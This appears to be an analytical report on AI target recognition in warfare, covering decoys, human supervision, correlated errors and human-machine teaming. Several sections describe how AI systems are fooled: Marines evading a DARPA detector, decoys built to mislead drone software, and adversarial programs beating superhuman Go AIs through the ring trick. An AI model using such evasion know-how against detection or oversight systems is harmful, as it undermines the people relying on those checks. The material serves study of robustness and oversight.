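Weather and camouflage make targets harder to recognize even in familiar places. Fog and snow remove detail from the picture, and leaves hide part of a vehicle's outline. CSIS reports that poor visibility and dense towns often confuse well-trained operators as well as software. Michael's drone unit could lock on only to targets that stood out clearly from their background. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* reports that lock-on systems also struggle to follow soldiers in woodland, and that the low-resolution cameras on most FPV drones make this worse.

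Recognition software can overlook a real target or report a false one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose a cautious setting finds 60 of 100 enemy vehicles and reports five false ones, while a looser setting finds 85 and reports 40 false ones. A supervised force can use the looser setting and have a person discard most of the false reports. An unsupervised weapon has to either attack the false targets too or use the cautious setting and miss 25 more vehicles. Human supervision can therefore help a force find more targets as well as prevent wrong attacks.

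### Eight Marines and a robot

DARPA once tested a system for detecting people against US Marines who were trying to evade it. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system so that it could learn to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot that carried it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. The software didn't detect any of the eight.

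The system had learned to detect people walking, and none of these Marines looked like a person walking. They worked out their disguises within a day, without needing to know the code. Someone watching the video would probably have noticed Marines giggling inside a box.

The test is old, and the software was immature. It was part of DARPA's Squad X programme, which was running field tests with Marines by 2019, according to *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019). A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that this was an early prototype, and that in the next experiment the team's detection "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment", but DARPA gave no figures for either experiment. Scharre also said the result didn't show what AI could do in 2023. He thinks the lasting problem is that soldiers face an enemy who keeps adapting, so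 there will always be cases developers didn't foresee.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use decoys heavily. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks and other equipment, mostly from China. The newer ones imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles as well as their shape. An infrared camera can help distinguish a working vehicle from an abandoned one, but it may not help against a decoy that gives off heat.

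Some decoys may now be meant to fool software. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied territory. The analysts who published the footage think Russia is probably trying to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. That is a guess about Russia's intentions, and the mannequins could also fool a human pilot watching poor video.

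Decoys and other tricks fool people. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), Édouard Maurin describes making a fake radio call for help from the Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk where he served, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check, which showed the Ukrainians that the Russians held the trench. Ukrinform reports that a Ukrainian gun crew made its howitzer look as if it were burning, and the Russian FPV drones hunting it turned away. Defense Express reported in December 2026 that Russian forces were placing obvious dummy weapons near well-hidden real ones to mislead Ukrainian drone operators.

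Russia also sends unarmed drones that look like armed Shaheds on radar. Maurin cites reports that they made up half the drones in Russian attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Human approval doesn't prevent wasted interceptors if the person sees the same misleading radar picture as the software.

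CSIS found that recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, because it picks up small differences and doesn't get tired. But the report also lists decoys among the main unsolved problems for recognition software, and it doesn't include how often decoys fool software or people. Maurin, whose company makes decoys, proposes that deception affects automated recognition but writes that he has not observed this. Software may learn to recognise a decoy from confirmed examples, so a new design may work only for a while.

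That period can be short. The Ukrainian company Zvook, whose sensors detect aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to train its software. It then updates all its stations remotely. Pictures of a well-hidden decoy may take longer to collect, because someone must first discover that it is a decoy. Russia also seems to have solved the problem that made a Lancet drone swerve away from an armoured vehicle and hit debris. Euromaidan Press reports that the Lancet now uses its lock-on function in about a third of attacks.

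An enemy can raise the share of attacks aimed at decoys by deploying more decoys, even if the software gets no worse at telling them from real vehicles. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of real vehicles and mistakes 20 per cent of decoys for real ones. With one decoy for each real vehicle, 18 per cent of the targets it identifies are decoys (20 out of 110). With four decoys for each vehicle, the share rises to 47 per cent (80 out of 170). The share of wrong attacks on a test range with few decoys is therefore a poor guide to the share against an enemy who has bought thousands.

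### What does 70 per cent accuracy mean?

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the country's Avengers software identifies "unique pieces of equipment" with about 70 per cent accuracy and takes 2.2 seconds on average. This is the best-known recent measurement from combat conditions. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* dates the announcement to 8 October 2025.

The ministry doesn't define its 70 per cent accuracy figure. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, describes it as the share of enemy vehicles and equipment that the software recognises. If so, Avengers misses 30 per cent, and the number of false reports is unknown. If the ministry means that 70 per cent of reports are correct, 3,600 of the 12,000 finds a week would be wrong. The ministry says that updates have greatly reduced false reports, but gives no numbers.

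The official claims about difficult conditions are also hard to reconcile. Digital State says Avengers can find camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light, but in October 2025 the ministry was still developing night detection.

Zvook reports false alarms in 1.6 per cent of cases, but it only has to pick out the sound of aircraft and missiles from other noises and tell a few types apart. That is a much narrower task than choosing targets on the ground, where software has to deal with wrecks, decoys, civilians and both armies' vehicles. No army has published the error rate of a weapon that chooses ground targets by itself in combat.

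### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

The most thorough research on fooling a very capable program comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the attacker, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo and letting it check how that copy would respond to possible moves. This took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

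The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against a version of the Go program KataGo that plays better than any human, yet the attacker itself loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. Human experts can learn the trick and use it to beat KataGo. The trick also works against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker never trained on.

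In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trick to its training, and the improved program no longer lost to the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games. Training that attacker took 6 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. It used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

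For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat almost all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker still won 81 per cent of games with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing power. The ring trick also worked against a Go program they built with a different kind of neural network.

*Beyond the Board* reports that one attacker's win rate against KataGo fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions before each move. But a later attacker won 56 per cent of games against a newer KataGo that searched just as deeply. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that the ring trick has an enormous number of variants, so attackers can easily find another one. No known study from 2025 or 2026 reports a successful defence.

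### From Go to weapons

These results suggest that better average performance alone won't make target-recognition software difficult to fool. KataGo was far better than any human and still lost to a player that had looked for its weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues note that a Go program should also be easier to defend than battlefield software, because an attacker can make only a limited number of moves and the program trains against an opponent from the start.

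An enemy would find it much harder to learn a weapon's weaknesses, though. The Go attackers could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, while an army usually sees only whether a drone hit or missed. A disguise also has to work from many angles and in changing weather. Encryption can keep an enemy from running the software in a captured drone, but the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was reportedly unencrypted.

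An enemy might be able to develop disguises without capturing a drone. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers often build on open-source vision models, which anyone can download. If disguises transfer between related programs as the ring trick does, an army could test them on its own copy of a public model. They may not transfer that well, since developers retrain these models on their own pictures.

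The Go research shows that weaknesses can survive serious efforts to remove them, but it isn't evidence that an enemy could fool a drone 97 per cent of the time.

### Does the supervisor notice?

A person can correct the software only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose ten of every 100 targets the software proposes are wrong. If a person notices eight of them, two wrong attacks remain, but if the wrong targets are good decoys and the person notices only two, eight remain. Supervision therefore helps most with mistakes that are obvious to a human, like those of the Marines' robot.

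Software can help by flagging uncertain identifications. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times article, describes screens on which Ukraine's Delta system marks Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and objects that could be either in orange. An officer can concentrate on the orange ones, though this doesn't help when the software marks a decoy in green. Delta also shows when other units have attacked a target, so an officer can avoid sending a drone to a vehicle that is already disabled, but a drone without a link can't receive those updates.

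People don't always check the computer's findings when they can. In 2003 a Patriot crew accepted the computer's wrong classification of a British jet. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven, whose detections are reviewed by people, had made American strikes more accurate or less harmful. In one of the cases, summarised by Bureau of AI, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends during a 2019 raid in Syria. A ground commander called in an attack, which killed the friends. The farm worker lost an arm.

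In that case the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the deadly mistake was about who was inside. The investigation also found that strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, though changes in American policy contributed. The figures can't show whether Maven or its users made more mistakes than analysts would have without it.

### The same mistake in every copy

Drones running the same software may all make the same mistake at once, whereas human drone pilots make many mistakes but usually not all the same one. Suppose 100 drones each have a 10 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. On average, ten attacks go wrong whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are unrelated, the number will usually be between four and 16. If all the drones succeed or fail together, there is a 90 per cent chance that no attack goes wrong and a 10 per cent chance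 that all 100 do.

Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. With n drones, an error rate of e and a correlation of ρ between any two drones' errors, the variance in the number of wrong attacks is

n × e × (1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far results typically are from the average. For the 100 drones, it is 3 if their errors are unrelated. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to almost 10, which makes a day with 30 wrong attacks unlucky rather than practically impossible.

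An enemy can also cause such a widespread failure on purpose. Once it knows that a disguise works, it can use it along the whole front before a decisive attack. A commander who relies on one program then risks losing most of the force's striking power just as the attack comes. Using several programs would reduce this risk, though perhaps not by much, since the ring trick worked on Go programs from different developers.

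An error shared by every drone is easier to fix than errors that vary from pilot to pilot, because one update can correct every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its pilots one by one. The danger depends on how many attacks happen before the update. If an army launches 50 drones a day and needs a week to fix a fault, it launches 350 faulty drones in the meantime.

Supervised forces can also share errors if they all use the same software to find targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. If a software fault had made 2 per cent of those targets wrong and nobody had noticed, the United States would have struck at least 20 wrong targets that day. People can also share errors through training, as the Army had taught Patriot crews everywhere to trust the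 system.

### How many errors can autonomy afford?

The earlier break-even condition left out supervisors' mistakes. To include them, let s be the share of attacks that a supervised force loses to delay and broken links, m the share of its remaining attacks that go to wrong targets, and e the same share for an autonomous force. If both forces steer equally well and a wrong attack only wastes a weapon, autonomy is ahead when

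1 − e > (1 − s) × (1 − m).

A wrong attack on friendly troops does far more harm than one on a decoy or wreck. In the last column of this table, every wrong attack by the autonomous force hits its own side, and the commander counts each one as cancelling ten good hits. The supervised force sends 5 per cent of its attacks to wrong targets, all decoys or wrecks.

| Attacks the supervised force loses by waiting | Highest error rate at which autonomy breaks even, if errors only waste weapons | The same, if every error hits friendly troops |
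|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 15% | 19% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 53% | 4.8% |

The limits in the last column rise if the supervised force also sometimes hits its own side. For example, if 1 per cent of its attacks do so, the limits rise by half to one percentage point.

Under heavy jamming, even poor software is worth using against targets far from anyone else. A cheap drone that hits an inflatable tank may cost its owner less than the decoy cost the enemy, though the real tank survives. The trade is much worse for an expensive missile. If 30 per cent of an autonomous weapon's attacks went to wrong targets, which is one reading of the Avengers figure, a supervised force would have to lose more than about a quarter of its attacks while waiting for approval before autonomy did better. Crews that approve targets early may lose far fewer.

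Near friendly troops, the software would usually have to be wrong less than 1 or 2 per cent of the time, and no published combat figure comes close to showing such a low error rate. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons for this reason. Ten good hits may not make up for one such mistake. In 2003, the loss of a single F-18 led to the ban on Patriot units firing without permission.

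Civilian deaths can harm an army too, because it can lose the support of allies and local people, but a commander can't simply offset them with good hits. The law of war forbids attacks that don't distinguish civilians from military targets, so a weapon could pass the test in the table and still be illegal to use in a town.

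## Do humans and machines together outperform machines alone?

A person who checks a weapon's targets can stop wrong attacks but can also reject valid targets. If rejecting valid targets loses more than preventing wrong attacks gains, the weapon would do better alone, even with a perfect communications link and no delay. Human control therefore keeps the loss in performance small only if people improve the machine's decisions, or at least don't make them much worse.

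Many experiments compare a team with people working alone, which answers a different question. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate the two results. Let P(H) be how well people do alone, P(A) how well the AI does alone and P(H+A) how well they do together. Then

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A).

If people alone score 60, the AI alone 90 and the two together 80, the team does 20 points better than the people but 10 points worse than the AI. An army choosing between supervised and fully autonomous weapons needs to know how the team compares with the AI alone.

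### Two amateurs with three computers

Much of the optimism about human-machine teams comes from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced a form of the game in which players could consult a chess program, or engine. Freestyle tournaments later allowed any mix of people and computers, including computers on their own.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the best-known freestyle chess tournament in June 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three computers and four engines. Some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would be expected to score about one point in 300 games.

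The amateurs' opponents in the final were also a team, a 14-year-old grandmaster and another strong player with their computers. So the final shows that skill at using engines can outweigh skill at chess, but not that teams beat machines. The lone machines had been eliminated earlier, including two versions of Hydra, a very powerful chess computer. Hydra's team said in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* that barely tested software had hurt one version's results.

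Teams had an edge over the next few years, though not an overwhelming one. By June 2007, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), a 32-processor machine playing alone had come first among 112 participants in the stage before a final. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* later used a newer engine to evaluate the moves from the 2005–2008 tournaments. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched the engine's, but slightly fewer than half of the top places when ranked by the size of their mistakes.

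The latest direct count found is in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). After 18 of 29 rounds, human-machine teams had won 24 games against lone chess engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. That is 56 per cent of the points, or about 54 per cent after correcting for teams having the white pieces more often. If neither side were better, a gap that large between wins and losses would appear about one time in ten. Against one private engine on very powerful hardware, the teams only broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

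Nickel, who directed the tournament, explains that people helped by comparing engines that disagreed, steering towards positions that the opposing engine played badly and deciding which lines deserved more time. But they also lost time and made mistakes operating the computers.

The early teams' edge may have come partly from combining different programs, since they could consult several chess engines while a lone machine normally ran one. Some of the work of combining programs doesn't need a person. Shoresh (2024), *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated teams by pairing a program that imitates human players with a much stronger engine. The combination could in principle do much better than either program alone, and a neural network learned to recognise which partner had the advantage better than an expert did.

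Human skill now makes almost no difference in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and can use engines. The Spectator counted one win in 120 games of a recent world championship final, excluding results caused by a clerical error or one player's forfeits. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins in the next final, which ended in August 2025, and all ten wins followed a player's death. These games were between assisted players, so they don't show how an engine would have done alone.

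Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once a machine is far better at a decision, a person has many more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it. They call such a person an "asymmetric error channel", though they think people can still help by setting goals or choosing which tools to use. Chess also suits machines unusually well, because an engine is always given the exact position and side of every piece, while the software in an attack drone may get a target's position or side wrong.

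### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, covering many kinds of task. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes below are differences between average scores, measured in standard deviations.

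| Comparison | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the teams did worse than whichever partner was better alone. In one of the studies, the team did better than either partner at recognising birds (people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent), but worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (people 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent).

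Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. This hypothesis fits both tasks. The effect of teaming also depended on the kind of task. It reduced performance when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as in approving a target. It may have improved performance when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss.

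In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, much as a weapon's supervisor does. Showing the person an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

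The participants included doctors, students and online workers, so an army can't use the averages to predict how its own operators would do. The experiments are also dated, because software has improved a great deal since mid-2023. It probably now beats people at more of these tasks, which would put more teams in the bottom row of the table. Researchers have done little to check this recently, at least in chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that examined whether people and AI complement each other. None of the seven involved a language model.

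### The same check on better software

For weapons, the value of a human check also depends on how much harm a wrong attack does. Suppose a supervisor stops half of the wrong targets that the software proposes but also rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. The check helps overall only if the harm it prevents outweighs the loss from rejecting those right targets.

| Wrong targets per 100 proposed | Wrong attacks stopped | Good attacks lost | Good hits a wrong attack must cancel for the check to break even |
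|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

When the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the supervisor's check helps only if each wrong attack cancels more than 0.4 of a good hit. Wasting a cheap drone probably does less harm than that, but wasting a scarce missile may do more. If the software's error rate falls to 2 per cent and the supervisor's error rates stay the same, the check does more harm than good unless each wrong attack cancels about five good hits. Near friendly troops, where a commander might count a wrong attack as cancelling ten good hits, the check still helps in every row. A simple accuracy score would not show this, because a missed truck and a hit on friendly soldiers each count as one mistake.

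### Planning air battles with AI

In the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), companies have about two weeks to build and test software for officers who direct air battles. The second experiment, in summer 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with about the same accuracy.

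Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the experiments, gave more modest figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's options wouldn't have worked, he said, such as choosing an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud.

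The 30-fold figure may come from the most productive tools. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Reviewing those 300 at ten seconds each would take a person 50 minutes, three times as long as the human-only teams took to plan.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and tools planned whole courses of action, such as how to protect a drifting warship. Henley (2026), in the Air Force news release *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes.

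Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The human planners were trained mainly in air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them problems that also involved sea, space and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and under time pressure people forgot or misremembered what was in them. The company behind the best tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the text so its software could use them. The headline figures also compared the best of several tools with people in general.

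Neither experiment's published results compare a human-machine team with software alone. The second compared people using software with people working without it, while the published figures from the third compare software with people. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on, but nobody has published a score for the plans after people had worked on them. A team using the 97 per cent tool could fix at most three bad plans in every 100, and would do worse than the software alone if it spoiled more good plans than it fixed bad ones. In the second experiment, one algorithm produced valid recommendations only 70 per cent of the time, so a careful person would have had much more to correct.

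A follow-up in May 2026 combined several of the tools. Captain Adam Sochia says in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could do five or six with the software. A week's practice may explain some of that gain, and software alone might have been faster. Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. People might do better on those, but judges will find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

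### When people stop checking

People often follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) calls this automation bias and warns that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Experts do it too. In one game of the 2014 freestyle chess tournament, a player missed a winning queen move because several engines rated it no better than a draw. His opponent noticed the danger while the player was still thinking.

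Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who presented the Pentagon's revised directive in 2023, studied the problem in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse supervisors than no course. But the participants did not have a soldier's training or responsibility.

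Too little trust also does damage. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it was dangerous. The soldiers in the SESU simulations kept interrupting their robots. Sometimes it is better not to intervene. Kahn points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches of the F/A-18 from carriers, because the flight computer handles the launch more reliably than they would.

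Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, think people will add little or nothing in high-intensity war. In an essay, they predict that overloaded officers will improvise. Some will approve many small decisions at once, others will accept whatever the AI recommends, and a few will change the system's settings without permission. In each case the machine makes the decisions even though a person is formally in charge.

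Their best evidence is the testimony of Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that reportedly picked bombing targets in Gaza. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Cipher Brief also cites Gaza as an example of such rubber-stamping and warns that the same could happen in Ukraine.

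Sixty checks at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone doesn't explain why that officer spent so little time on each. The pressure may have come from the queue. Another officer spoke of 36,000 targets waiting, which at five minutes each would take 3,000 hours, or a month's work for about 19 people. An army could assign that many people to check bombing targets that will still be there next month, if it were willing to let the queue move more slowly.

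Hill and Gerras assume that nobody can slow the pace at which targets come up for approval. That is true of a missile attack, but most attacks leave more time. They also wrongly treat any approval of targets in groups as a loss of control. It is a loss of control when someone approves 50 buildings without looking at them, but not when an officer has studied a column of tanks before approving it as a target.

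### A different job for the person

People might add more if they didn't repeat the machine's work. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) distinguishes substitution, in which the most capable person or machine does the job alone, from complementation, in which each does what it is good at. It compares combat AI to the elephants of ancient armies. A driver, the mahout, managed the animal while soldiers on its back fought.

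Under one scheme, soldiers supervise the weapons and a separate group of operators watches the AI. The operators compare the behaviour of several models with different designs or training, and replace one when it starts to fail. An enemy that has learned to fool one model then has to start again with its replacement.

The paper offers historical analogies but no experiment. In one, the people of Megara drove burning pigs at an army's elephants in 266 BC, and the elephants fled. The army afterwards kept pigs among its elephants so that the elephants would get used to them. The story shows how a surprise can defeat a trained animal, but the army's remedy was more training rather than a better driver during battle.

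The paper also cites chess as evidence that people and machines together outperform either alone. Early freestyle chess results give this some support, and comparing several engines was one of the things people did well. But Shoresh's network learned to choose between two partners without human help, so software might eventually take over switching between engines too. The software would need experience to learn from, and an army has none when the enemy tries a trick for the first time.

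The operator in this scheme chooses between models and doesn't approve targets. The scheme could work with weapons that wait for human approval or with weapons that don't, so its success wouldn't show that human approval wins battles. Feldman and colleagues also want AI "proxy operators", trained by watching the human ones, to take over when jamming cuts the link and no person can approve or stop anything.

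### When does a person add something?

The bird experiment suggests that a person helps most when they are better than the software at the task. People are probably still better than at least some software at identifying targets that are partly hidden, damaged or disguised, and an army can direct their attention to those cases. Suppose the software has high confidence in 80 of 100 targets and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, but has low confidence in the other 20 and gets 40 per cent of those wrong. A person who checks only the 20 sees eight of the nine or ten errors and, at 20 seconds each, needs under seven minutes, compared with 33 minutes for all 100. They also cannot wrongly reject good targets among the 80. But nobody individually approves those 80, so the most effective team may not be one in which a person approves every attack.

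Unfamiliar situations don't always favour people. In the third DASH experiment, the problems were new to everyone, but the briefing contained the facts needed to solve them, and software doesn't lose facts it has been given. A person has a better chance when neither the training data nor the briefing covers the situation, as when Marines hid under a cardboard box in DARPA's test.

A human supervisor's clearest advantage is knowing something the software hasn't received. Suppose both armies drive the same model of pickup, and on a normal day 2 per cent of those on one road are friendly. A friendly unit then calls to say it is withdrawing along that road, and for the next hour half the pickups there are friendly. Even software that recognises the pickup perfectly would be wrong in half its attacks, but someone who heard the call could stop the attacks. The army could enter the warning into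 its network for the software to use, but a drone without a link wouldn't receive it.

The person also needs time to connect the call with the pickup on the screen. If an officer has two minutes while a drone approaches, they can ask the unit where it is. With only 20 seconds and ten more targets waiting, they will probably have to rely on the image, which the software has already assessed.
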